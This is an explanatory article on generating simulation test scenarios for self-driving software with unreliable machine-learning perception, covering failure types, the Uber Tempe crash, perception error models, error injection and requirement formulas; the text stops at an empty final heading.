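# Generating test scenarios for self-driving software that relies on unreliable machine-learning perception

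## How driving software depends on perception, and why the two are tested together

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving without a human driver. Such systems already run driverless taxis in several American cities. Neural networks compile a list of nearby objects from sensor data, and the system steers and brakes based on that list. The list is sometimes wrong. It may omit a pedestrian, label one as a bicycle, or include one a second late. Most of these errors do no harm. To find the ones that would cause a crash, engineers build traffic situations in a simulator, make perception fail in them, and record what the car does. A scenario is a description of a traffic situation over time, and scenario generation is the work of devising scenarios and the perception errors that go into them.

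### From sensors to brakes

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual design as a chain of modules that starts with the sensors. Cameras deliver images, radar measures distance with radio waves, and lidar measures it with laser light, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points. The perception module, which consists mostly of neural networks, uses this raw data to describe the surroundings, locate the car on its map, and read lane markings and traffic lights.

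The core of that description is usually an object list. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) treats this list as the interface between perception and the rest of the system. Each entry gives the type, position and speed of one road user or other movable object. Perception also links the entries for the same object, such as a pedestrian, from one frame to the next. The linked entries form a track, which holds the object's history.

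The control software is everything that runs after perception. It begins with prediction, which estimates where each listed object will go, often as several possible paths. Planning then chooses a path and speed that keep the ego vehicle (the car under test) clear of the predicted paths. A final step converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

In this design the planner receives the object list but not the camera image, so it does not account for a pedestrian missing from the list, even if a human could easily see her in the image. Some systems have no object list. In the end-to-end designs that Tang and colleagues describe, a single neural network converts sensor data directly into driving commands. Perception can fail just as badly in these systems, but engineers cannot look for the error in an object list.

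### How perception fails

Hoss and colleagues divide the uncertainties in an object list into existence, state and classification uncertainties. Existence errors are missed detections (false negatives) and false detections (false positives, or ghost objects). If perception misses a pedestrian, the car doesn't brake for them, while a ghost object can make the car brake hard for no reason and risk being hit from behind. Designers can usually reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other, by changing how much evidence perception needs before it lists an object. A late detection is a missed detection until the object is listed, and its severity depends on how far the car travels before then.

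State errors are errors in an object's position, size or speed. If perception places a pedestrian a metre too far to one side, the software may treat her as being on the pavement. If it underestimates her speed, the software may predict that she won't reach the car's lane in time to be in its way. Classification errors, such as labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist, can also make predictions wrong, because the predicted movement depends on the type of road user.

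Unstable tracks are harder to notice. Perception may lose an object for a few frames and then list it as a new one, or the class it assigns to the object may keep changing. Any single frame can look tolerable, but each of these errors breaks off the object's history, which shows the direction it is moving.

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system on the market that uses only cameras and requires human supervision. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in a group of crashes in glare and similar conditions, the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

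### The same error in different situations

A short calculation shows why a list of perception errors says little about danger. Suppose that a pedestrian is standing in the lane, that the car cannot swerve, and that it brakes at full strength as soon as it begins to brake. Its stopping distance, counted from the point at which the pedestrian first becomes visible, is

d = v (t_delay + t_missed) + v² / 2a

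where v is the speed, a the deceleration, t_delay the normal reaction time of the system and t_missed the time for which perception fails to list the pedestrian. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.3 s and braking at 7 m/s², the car rolls 4.5 m before it brakes and 16.1 m while braking, 20.6 m in all. A pedestrian first visible at 30 m is safe.

One second of missed detections means the car travels another 15 m before braking. It then begins to brake only 10.5 m from the pedestrian and hits her at about 8.8 m/s, or 32 km/h. If she is visible at 60 m, the car stops more than 24 m short of her despite the same lapse.

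| Speed | First visible at | Missed for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 30 m | 0 s | stops 9.4 m short |
| 15 m/s | 30 m | 1 s | hits at 8.8 m/s |
| 15 m/s | 60 m | 1 s | stops 24.4 m short |
| 10 m/s | 30 m | 1 s | stops 9.9 m short |
| 20 m/s | 30 m | 0 s | hits at 8.0 m/s |

Whether a perception error is dangerous therefore depends on the situation in which it occurs. At 15 m/s, the car can fail to detect the pedestrian for about 0.6 s and still stop in time if she appears at 30 m, or for about 2.6 s if she appears at 60 m. A detection rate averaged over all the pedestrians in a dataset cannot distinguish these cases, and neither can a test of the control software that always supplies a perfect object list.

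The car at 20 m/s crashes even though perception makes no mistake. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, warn that many published methods generate situations the tested vehicle could not handle, and so fail it unfairly, which they call false rejection. The planner may still be at fault, however, since a careful driver might have passed a row of parked vans at 10 m/s. Short sight distances do occur on real roads. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation.

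### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the system classified her and where it expected her to go. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s.

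| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's path |
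| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system detected her early and tracked her until the impact, but it failed to use her classification to predict her path correctly. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, explains that the software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its class. The software assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated that object's current position as fixed. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's past positions.

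Those past positions showed that she was moving sideways across the road, but the software discarded them each time it changed her label. The labels also led it to predict the wrong movements, because it assumed that a bicycle follows its lane and an unknown object stays where it is. The software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for an object that it had continually classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

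The delay left too little distance to brake. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 48 m from the point of impact 2.5 s before the crash, when the system predicted that a bicycle would stay in the left lane. Braking within the system's own limits (7 m/s², with a cap on how quickly deceleration could increase) would have taken about 42 m, so a correct prediction at that moment could just have been enough for the car to stop in time. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 s before impact, about 22 m remained.

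Even then the system did not brake at once, because Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had added a one-second pause in which it held back braking while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. By the end of the pause, the hardest braking the system was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision. In that case, the system was designed only to sound a warning and slow the car gradually. The car struck the pedestrian at 39 mph (17 m/s).

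The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. The software failure involved both perception and prediction. Perception kept changing the object's label, and the predictor discarded the object's past positions each time the label changed. Either flaw would have done much less harm without the other. Uber later changed the predictor to keep past positions when an object's label changed, and removed the pause.

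Recalls from 2026 show a similar link between perception and driving decisions in driverless fleets. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox filed in July, one of the company's empty robotaxis drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene on 20 June, then braked hard while trying to steer away. Zoox found no injuries, but recalled the software on all 105 affected vehicles because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. In the same month, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to wrong priorities among hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", and the remedy changed both recognition and priorities.

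### Why road mileage is not enough

Before the crash, Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. A dangerous combination requires an unusual situation and an unusual perception error at the same moment, and this rarely happens in ordinary driving. Suppose a pedestrian steps out at close range once every 100,000 km, and perception loses the pedestrian for a second in one of every thousand such encounters. If the two are independent, the combination occurs once every 100 million km. They may well not be independent, since darkness can both shorten the distance at which a pedestrian becomes visible and make the cameras less reliable, but road testing can show the true rate only after the crashes have happened.

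Testers on a public road also cannot choose which situations they meet, and cannot ethically send a person out in front of a car to see whether it stops. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, a review of 110 studies by Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), describes real-world testing as risky, costly and insufficient to cover rare but critical scenarios. Demonstrating safety statistically would take billions of miles of driving.

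Simulation lets testers choose the situation, so they need a precise way to describe it. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes three levels of detail in common use. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van ahead of the ego vehicle". A logical scenario gives ranges for its parameters, such as a speed of 10 to 20 m/s and a first-visible distance of 15 to 60 m, sometimes with probabilities attached. A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as 15 m/s and 30 m, which is necessary before a simulator can run it. The parameters may concern the road layout, signs and traffic lights, temporary changes such as construction sites, moving objects, or weather and light. Ten parameters with ten values each produce ten billion concrete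 scenarios.

A test scenario is fair only if it falls within the system's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. Uber's domain in Tempe covered mapped urban and rural routes up to 45 mph, by day or night, without heavy rain or snow. The crash happened within that domain, but the system's design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Defining the permitted conditions does not identify all the events that can occur in them.

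### Open and closed loops

After the crash, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its newer software. The company reported that this version would have classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 s before the original time of impact, at a distance of about 88 m, and would have started braking more than 4 s before that time. Tests on recordings are open-loop, meaning the car's actions do not change what it senses next. They are cheap and repeatable and use real sensor data, so they are well suited to judging perception. But once the new software brakes, the recording no longer matches what the car would sense, because it came from a car that kept its speed. Zhong and colleagues exclude simulations built on recorded datasets from their survey partly for this reason.

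Volvo, which had built the car, simulated the same crash with its own factory-fitted emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's system drove. It ran 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Braking changed what followed in these simulations, because a slower car gave her time to walk clear. But the model assumed ideal sensors, so it could not show what would have happened if the car's classification of her had kept changing.

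In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's actions change what it senses next. Many times a second, the simulator moves the car according to its commands and computes new input from the new position. One error can therefore lead to another. For example, a car that swerves to avoid an object that isn't there may lose sight of a real cyclist. Slowing down at the first doubtful detection, by contrast, gives perception more time to settle.

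Li and colleagues represent a test case as the initial state q₀ of the ego vehicle and a sequence of states s₀, …, sₙ of the objects around it; the ego vehicle's later states q₁, …, qₙ are its response. Because perception is unreliable, the control software receives only a distorted version of each sᵢ, and the distortion may depend on the ego vehicle's position. A closed-loop test must therefore generate the distortion during the run, either by running the real perception networks on simulated sensor data or by using a perception error model, a statistical model that turns the true state of the road into the faulty object list perception would output.

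## Three ways to put perception failures into a simulated test

A simulator stores the true position of every object in its scene, so a simulated car perceives the road perfectly unless the tester introduces perception failures. One way is to generate artificial camera images and lidar points and run the real perception network on them. Another is to replace the network with a perception error model, which draws errors at random from the statistics of real recordings. A third is to insert a chosen error directly, such as deleting one pedestrian from the object list for one second.

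### Running the real network on simulated sensor data

At each time step, the simulator renders the images the car's cameras would record and computes where the lidar's beams would land. The perception network processes this artificial data as it would process real data, and the control software acts on the resulting object list. The network's errors therefore appear in the test without anyone having to specify them. These can include ghost objects, broken tracks, wrong labels and delays, such as taking eight frames to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes.

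This takes a lot of computing because a simulated camera has to deliver images at the real camera's full resolution and frame rate. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, judged the approach too computationally demanding to scale well, and the physics of sensors too hard to simulate faithfully. A network may also fail on a rendered image because of a flaw in the rendering. Piazzoni and colleagues add that judging whether a ghost object in such a test is realistic requires knowing how often and why ghosts appear on real roads, which already amounts to modelling the errors.

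Testers also have little control over which errors occur. To make the network stop detecting a pedestrian for exactly one second, they have to adjust the light, the rain or the pedestrian's clothes until it happens. They can speed this up by damaging the sensor data, for example by blacking out part of an image, but they still cannot control what the network detects in the damaged image.

### Replacing the network with an error model

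Let W be the true object list, S the sensors and P the perception software. The control software receives

W̃ = P(S(W)) = W + ε

and a perception error model is a function that skips S and P and approximates their combined result:

PEM(W) ≈ W + ε

The term ε stands for every difference between the true list and the perceived one. The plus sign is loose notation, because a difference such as a missing cyclist is not a number one can add.

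Fitting such a model requires recordings in which the true objects are known. Piazzoni and colleagues used nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Each scene lasts 20 seconds, with the true objects labeled twice a second. The researchers replayed the raw sensor data to the perception module of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and matched the objects in its output to true objects within 10 m. They counted true objects without a match as missed.

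How often perception misses an object depends on where the object is and how much of it is visible. A distant pedestrian fills few pixels and reflects few laser pulses, and a parked van may hide half of her. A single average detection rate would give a half-hidden pedestrian at 50 m the same chance of detection as one in plain view at 10 m, and would make scenarios with parked vans look safer than they are. The model therefore divides the car's surroundings into sectors of 30° and rings 10 m wide, and splits each zone by how much of the object is visible (up to 40%, 40 to 60%, 60 to 80%, or over 80%). Each combination, or cell, has its own statistics.

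Within a cell, a Markov chain governs detection. This is a random process in which the chances for the next step depend only on the present state, here "detected" or "missed". The probability of moving from state k to state l is a simple count from the recordings:

A_kl = (steps from k to l) / (all steps that start in k)

Suppose perception missed an object in a given cell at 200 time steps, and missed it again one step later in 150 of those cases. The model then assigns a probability of 0.75 that an object missed in that cell will also be missed at the next step.

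For each detected object, the model then draws a position error from a normal distribution with the cell's own mean and spread. The distance error is the ratio of perceived to true distance, and the direction error is a difference in angle, so the same ratio or angle displaces a distant object more than a near one. With a ratio of 1.1, a pedestrian 10 m away appears 1 m too far away, and one 50 m away appears 5 m too far away. An angular error of 1° shifts the pedestrian sideways by 17 cm at 10 m and by 87 cm at 50 m.

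That makes seven numbers per cell, two for the chain and five for the normal distribution. A grid reaching out to 100 m would have 480 cells and 3,360 numbers, many of them based on very few observations. The fitting procedure therefore pulls the values of a cell with little data towards the average of its neighbours with the same visibility, while a cell with plenty of data keeps its own values.

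### Why the errors must last

The model needs the Markov chain because misses tend to come one after another. Suppose that perception runs at ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses her in ten given frames in a row is

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

Now suppose that the overall rate is still 10%, but that one miss follows another with probability 0.9. The probability becomes

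0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.039

which is about one in 26 instead of one in ten billion. Ten frames are one second, the lapse that caused the collision at 15 m/s with a pedestrian first visible at 30 m. An error model with independent misses would practically never produce that crash, even though its detection rate is exactly right.

The transition probabilities are valid only for the time step at which they were fitted. If a missed object has a 0.9 probability of staying missed at the next step, the average gap lasts one second at ten steps a second but five seconds at two steps a second. nuScenes has labels only every half second, so a model fitted to it can leave out gaps that begin and end between two labels.

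### The camera and lidar comparison

Piazzoni and colleagues fitted three error models to Apollo's perception: one for the front camera alone, one for lidar alone, and one for camera, lidar and radar together. They then connected each model to Apollo's control software in SVL, an open-source driving simulator. In one scenario, a pedestrian crosses in front of the car on a straight road. In another, the car catches up with a vehicle travelling at 7 m/s, and the remaining scenario combines the two. Because the errors are random, they ran every combination of model and scenario 500 times. They regarded a distance of less than 1 m as being as serious as a collision. *PEM* gives the share of runs in which this happened:

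| Perception model | Pedestrian crosses | Slower vehicle ahead | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Lidar only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The difference came from position errors, not from the detection rate. The camera model detected the crossing pedestrian about as often as the other two models did, and its detection rate straight ahead of the car fell more slowly with distance than theirs. But it placed her so inaccurately that the control software did not detect the coming collision. The combined scenario was less dangerous than the pedestrian alone because the vehicle ahead made the car drive more slowly.

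Developers usually grade object detectors by mean average precision, a score that combines missed and false detections, and by how much the perceived box around an object overlaps the true one. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that such scores leave out how long a gap in detection lasts, whether a misplaced box is too near or too far, and whether the object matters for the car's path. Better metrics could include all of these, but no metric for perception alone can account for the control software, since one planner may handle ghost objects well and wrong labels badly, while another does the opposite.

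The result concerns one perception module with one front camera, so it is little evidence about camera-only driving in general. Even for this module, 500 runs without a near miss are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a near miss in about one run in 170. The paper's criterion for a valid error model is that the car behaves the same with it as with the real perception. Checking this for a model fitted to real recordings would require tests with a physical car. The paper proposes a more modest check of whether the modelled errors have the same size and distribution as the real ones.

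### Richer and simpler error models

Apollo's error model can drop or misplace an object, but it cannot add one that isn't there, because it computes errors only for objects that exist. It also treats each object separately. Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) point out in *EMPERROR* that real detectors often list the same object twice, and that their errors for neighbouring objects are correlated. For example, detectors that use only cameras tend to list one car at several distances along the same line of sight.

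Their error model is a neural network that takes the true objects, a map and a set of random numbers, and outputs a faulty object list. Different random numbers produce different errors for the same scene, and spare slots not tied to any true object let the model report objects that aren't there (ghosts). They trained it to imitate three camera-based detectors, then searched for random numbers whose errors would make a learned planner collide. The planner's collision rate rose by up to 85%. Because the search picks the worst of the plausible errors, this figure shows how much harm they can do but not how often they would do it.

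Simple error models have the advantage that one can prove things about them. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025), Yan, Zhang and colleagues consider two classes of error: misdetections, which come and go as a Markov chain, and random measurement noise. A companion paper, *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), adds bias, an unknown but limited offset such as that of a badly aligned sensor. It writes the measurement as

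y = C_i x + D_i w + E_i v

where x is the car's deviation from the state it should be in, w the noise, v the bias and i the current state of the chain. When perception loses the vehicle ahead, C_i changes so that the measured distance drops out.

From this the two papers derive conditions under which the average squared deviation remains bounded. The first also simulates a car following another, where perception loses the leading car for an average of a quarter of a second at a time. Under the paper's transition rates, the leading car is missing about 11% of the time in the easier tests and 43% in the hardest. All four controllers tested could hold the distance when the leading car was missing 11% of the time and drove at constant speed, but only the one the authors had designed for such errors could do so when the car was missing 43% of the time and its speed varied. However, the proofs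 assume linear equations of motion and known error rates, and the authors note that the rates may vary with weather, traffic and light.

### Writing chosen errors into the object list

A tester can learn what the control software tolerates without knowing how often perception fails. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues alter the object list as it passes from perception to control. They include six types of alteration, which they call hallucinations by analogy with the false but plausible output of language models.

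Their test takes place at a junction without traffic lights. Five vehicles with the right of way approach from the left at up to 54 km/h, and the ego vehicle has to find a gap and cross. OpenDS, an open-source driving simulator, runs the traffic. A simple controller written in MATLAB predicts the gaps and adjusts the ego vehicle's speed to reach the middle of one. The results come from 18,356 runs, 8,695 without injected errors and 9,661 with them. All of them ran on an ordinary laptop with 8 GB of memory.

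Without injection, the odds of a collision were about one in a hundred, and with injection they were 3.1 times as high. The table gives the factor for each type of error.

| Injected error | What the controller receives | Odds of a collision, relative to no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | a list without one of the vehicles | 5.2 |
| Blind region | a list without any vehicle in a sector 40° to 60° wide | 4.9 |
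| Angular drift | positions rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.5 |
| Phantom | a list with a vehicle that does not exist | 2.2 |
| Latency | information 0.29 or 0.58 s old | 1.8 |
| Linear drift | distances to the junction wrong by up to 100% | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

Missing information was thus more dangerous than distorted information, but this ranking depends heavily on the layout of the junction. A rotation of 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, whereas no rotation to the left had a significant effect. Hiding or inventing the first vehicle in the row raised the odds sixfold, while doing the same with the third reduced them to a quarter of the normal level. A delay of 0.29 s made no significant difference, but one of 0.58 s tripled the odds. Nascimento and colleagues warn against applying these numbers to other scenarios.

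Duration mattered here too. Permanent errors, which last until the end of the run, raised the odds by a factor of 3.9, and intermittent ones by 2.3. For intermittent errors, the software decided at random in every 14.5 ms cycle whether to activate the error. Even at the highest probability, 50%, an intermittent error lasted only about 29 ms on average, during which a car at 54 km/h travels less than half a metre. The factor of 3.9 probably understates the effect of permanent errors, because many of the "permanent" runs contained no error. The software decided once, at the start of each run, whether to activate it, with a probability between 1% and 50%, so on average only about 18% of these runs had one.

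This also casts doubt on another of the paper's findings. The smallest distance between the ego vehicle and another vehicle averaged 8.62 m without injection and 7.02 m with it, which the paper presents as evidence of a shrinking safety margin, even for errors that cause no additional collisions. In the permanent runs, this distance fell by an average of 1.73 m. If only 18% of those runs contained an error and the others were like the normal runs, the distance must have fallen by about 9.5 m on average in each affected run, which is more than the 8.62 m average without injection. Something other than the injected errors must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision figures do not have this problem. The odds of a collision were not significantly different from normal at activation probabilities of 1% and 5%, then rose steadily to 8.5 times the normal odds at 50%.

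### Realism, cost and retraining

Developers retrain perception networks often, and each time they must check which old test results still hold. Hanselmann and colleagues note that a detector's errors are specific to its architecture and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A retrained network may miss fewer pedestrians overall but go longer without detecting the ones it misses.

| Method | Realism of the errors | Cost | After retraining |
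|---|---|---|---|
| Real network on simulated data | real network, artificial input | high for every run | repeat the runs with the new network |
| Perception error model | real statistics, but only for the kinds of error in the model | labelled recordings at the start, then cheap runs | refit the model, then repeat the runs |
| Chosen errors | up to the tester | low | results for the control software still hold |

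Developers can refit an error model without new driving by running the new network on old recordings, but the recordings must cover the right conditions. A model fitted to a dataset without fog won't include the errors that fog causes. Piazzoni and colleagues observe that simulated sensors have the same limitation, because their designers need real data from fog to tune them.

Results from chosen errors stay valid longest because they describe only the control software. If a planner hits the pedestrian whenever perception loses her for more than 0.6 s at 30 m, it will do so whichever network supplies the object list. However, the test cannot show whether the network ever loses anyone for that long. It therefore makes sense to start with chosen errors, which reveal what the planner cannot tolerate and need little computation, and then use an error model to find out how likely those errors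 are. The computationally heavy runs with the real network can then focus on the few situations that are both dangerous and likely.

### When one network turns images into a path

End-to-end systems have no object list, so testers have to corrupt the camera images instead. Many recent ones are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take in camera images and text and output a planned path, sometimes with a written explanation. Retraining is also a bigger problem for end-to-end systems, because they have no separate control software whose old test results would still hold.

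Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, tested Alpamayo R1, an openly available driving model with 10 billion parameters from their employer, Nvidia. They altered the images in 1,996 recorded driving clips in eight ways: random pixel noise at four strengths (standard deviation σ = 10, 30, 50 and 70), fog at two strengths, darkening, and brightening. They then compared the path the model planned with the path the car had taken. They considered a noise level tolerable if the average path error grew by less than 15%.

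For all clips together the limit was 50, but it varied with the manoeuvre:

| Manoeuvre | Clips | Highest tolerable σ | 95% interval | Share of severe deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving right around an obstacle | 7 | 30 | 30 to 70 | 13.6% |
| Keeping the lane | 213 | 50 | 10 to 70 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 30 to 70 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 30 to 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 6.8% |
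| Stopping for a signal | 302 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 11.8% |
| Crossing an intersection | 344 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 8.8% |

Alpamayo gives a reason for each plan, such as slowing down because the vehicle ahead is braking. In about a third of the tests, the damaged images changed the reason, and the planned path shifted 5.3 times as far on average as in the other tests, a pattern the same two authors had first reported in *Lost in Fog* (2026). They sorted these shifts into six bands by size, and the last column gives the share in the two highest.

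Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single noise limit for all driving is misleading. They suggest that traffic lights and crossing vehicles remain recognisable in heavy noise because they contrast strongly with their surroundings, whereas following a car requires continuous estimates of distance. But when the model fails at a stop signal, it may go instead of stopping, which produces a large deviation.

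The differences between the limits are less certain than they appear in the table. The intervals overlap widely, and 70 was the strongest noise tested, so the true limits may be higher. For the clips with a classified manoeuvre, the overall limit is 50 rather than 70 only because the average path error at σ = 70 was 2.214 m, just above the 2.209 m the rule allowed. There is stronger evidence that failures are larger at stop signals than in lane keeping, because it comes from hundreds of cases of each. But the study did not count collisions, so a path that deviates into an empty lane scores as badly as one that deviates equally far towards a cyclist.

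Noise over the whole image also makes it hard to tell why a plan went wrong, because the model may have missed a pedestrian or the picture may have become worse everywhere. Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, separated the two causes in 691 nuScenes scenes with a road user in or near the car's path. They placed glare or a patch of dirt either over that road user or at the same height on the far side of the image. Covering the road user changed the plans of the three driving models tested, but the same damage elsewhere did not. Covering a road user in this way is the closest equivalent to a missed detection in a system without an object list.

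Two of the models, AutoVLA and Impromptu-VLA, kept or increased their speed when they could no longer see the hazard, and AutoVLA's plans led to more collisions. The third, Qwen-Drive, slowed down but collided more often in fog. AutoVLA and Qwen-Drive use the current image and three from the preceding 1.5 s. Persistence mattered again, since damage to all four images was dangerous but damage to the latest one alone had little effect on safety.

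These experiments were all open-loop tests on recordings. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) is even less like a driving test, since it examines how camera faults affect the answers that models, including the newer Alpamayo 1.5, give to questions about traffic scenes. To test an end-to-end system in a closed loop, the simulator has to generate new camera images at every step, which takes substantial resources, and the images may not be realistic. Guo and Song cite one such closed-loop benchmark, Bench2Drive-Robust, which subjects driving models to camera failures, errors in the car's measurement of its own motion, and delayed control. But its camera failures affect whole images or whole cameras, so it cannot separate the effect of a hidden pedestrian from that of a generally poor picture.

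## How a test decides whether a run was unsafe, and what caused it

A simulator can easily detect a collision, but a pass/fail verdict does little to help a search find one. Suppose a simulated car misses a pedestrian by 12 m in one run and by 0.4 m in another. Both runs pass, so a search that uses only the verdicts cannot favor scenarios like the second, and is effectively random until it finds a crash. The search needs a graded score that gets worse as a run comes closer to failure.

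### Measuring how close a run came to a crash

The simplest such score is the minimum distance, the smallest gap between the ego vehicle and any other road user during the run. It doesn't account for speed. A 1 m gap is ordinary when passing a parked car at walking pace, but alarming when passing a cyclist at 20 m/s. It also cannot rank collisions, because the gap is zero in all of them. And it can lead a search to the same kind of near-collision repeatedly. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) reports this problem in AV-Fuzzer, an earlier scenario generator with a distance-based score.

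Time to collision is the time left before two road users collide if both move as predicted, usually at constant speed. For a car following another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a gap of 20 m that shrinks by 5 m/s gives 4 s. If the predicted positions never coincide, the value is infinite. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* that this is common at junctions, where two paths cross but the predictions rarely put both cars at the crossing point at the same time. A car driving 2 m behind another at the same 20 m/s also has an infinite time to collision, although it would hit the leading car if that car braked hard.

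Westhofen and colleagues recommend using several metrics together. For example, the distance of closest encounter is the smallest predicted gap, which is informative even when no collision is predicted. The time to manoeuvre is the latest moment at which a given manoeuvre, such as braking, can still prevent a predicted collision.

Impact speed, the speed at which the vehicles or people collide, distinguishes a light bump from a fatal crash. But it is zero for every run without a collision, so it cannot guide a search towards a first collision. It also doesn't account for who was hit. A search can first minimise distance until it finds a crash, then maximise impact speed.

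Using a graded score means assuming that a car that handles a hard scenario will also handle easier versions of it. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving systems, and most did not meet this assumption. A low score is therefore a hint about where to look for failures, but a run counts as a failure only if a violation is observed.

### Writing requirements as formulas

Engineers often want to test more than one distance or speed, and to say when each condition must hold. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its main operators are "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇), and a time interval turns "eventually" into "within t seconds" (◇[0,t]). The requirement to keep at least 1.5 m from everything is

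□ (gap ≥ 1.5 m)

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) uses such formulas both to judge runs and to score them. The score, called the robustness value, is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Suppose the gap at four moments is 8.0, 4.2, 1.9 and 2.5 m. The margins over the required 1.5 m are 6.5, 2.7, 0.4 and 1.0 m. Because the formula says "always", the robustness value is the smallest margin, 0.4. The run would still pass if every gap shrank by less than 0.4 m. If the third gap were 1.2 m, the value would be −0.3.

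"Eventually" takes the largest margin instead of the smallest. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. Any formula therefore yields a single number, which an optimiser can try to push below zero. If a formula mixes units, the engineer may need to rescale the margins. For example, "Keep 1.5 m away and stay below 15 m/s" compares a margin in metres with one in metres per second, and without rescaling, the numerically smaller one becomes the score.

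The same language can express requirements on perception. That an object must be correctly classified within one second of becoming visible becomes

□ ((visible ∧ ¬correct) → ◇[0,1] (correct ∨ ¬visible))

Whenever a visible object is not correctly classified, it must be correctly classified or go out of view within one second. The Uber car in Tempe first detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before impact and never classified her as one, so it would have violated this requirement 4.6 s before the crash.

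However, a label that is correct for only one frame in every second satisfies the formula, even though flickering labels were part of what went wrong in Tempe. A stricter version would require the label to stay correct for some time. The formula also barely distinguishes degrees of success or failure, because "visible" and "correct" are either true or false. Scoring each run as one second minus the delay solves this. A correct label after 0.7 s scores 0.3, and one after 1.4 s scores −0.4.

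### What the car has to do to pass

A requirement that only forbids collisions lets some runs pass by luck. Li and colleagues call this false acceptance and give the example of a car that reaches a green light and can drive through without changing speed. The result is the same whether the car handled the light properly or ignored it, so a useful test forces the car to do something observable.

In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) of the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics list 21 such actions for highways, cities and freight hubs, including changing lanes and turning left across oncoming traffic. Combining an action with particular conditions from the operational design domain gives a family of scenarios with its own pass criteria. In their example, a car has to change lanes on a wet highway at night while another vehicle cuts into the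 target lane, with an initial time to collision of 1.5 s. To pass, the car must keep the time to collision above a minimum that is 20% higher than in good conditions, limit its sideways acceleration to suit the slippery road, and settle near the centre of the new lane within 3 s.

The paper presents the list as illustrative and leaves most of the thresholds open. The lane-change criteria concern only how the car moves, so a failed run does not show whether perception or control caused the failure.

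### Unavoidable collisions and other drivers' mistakes

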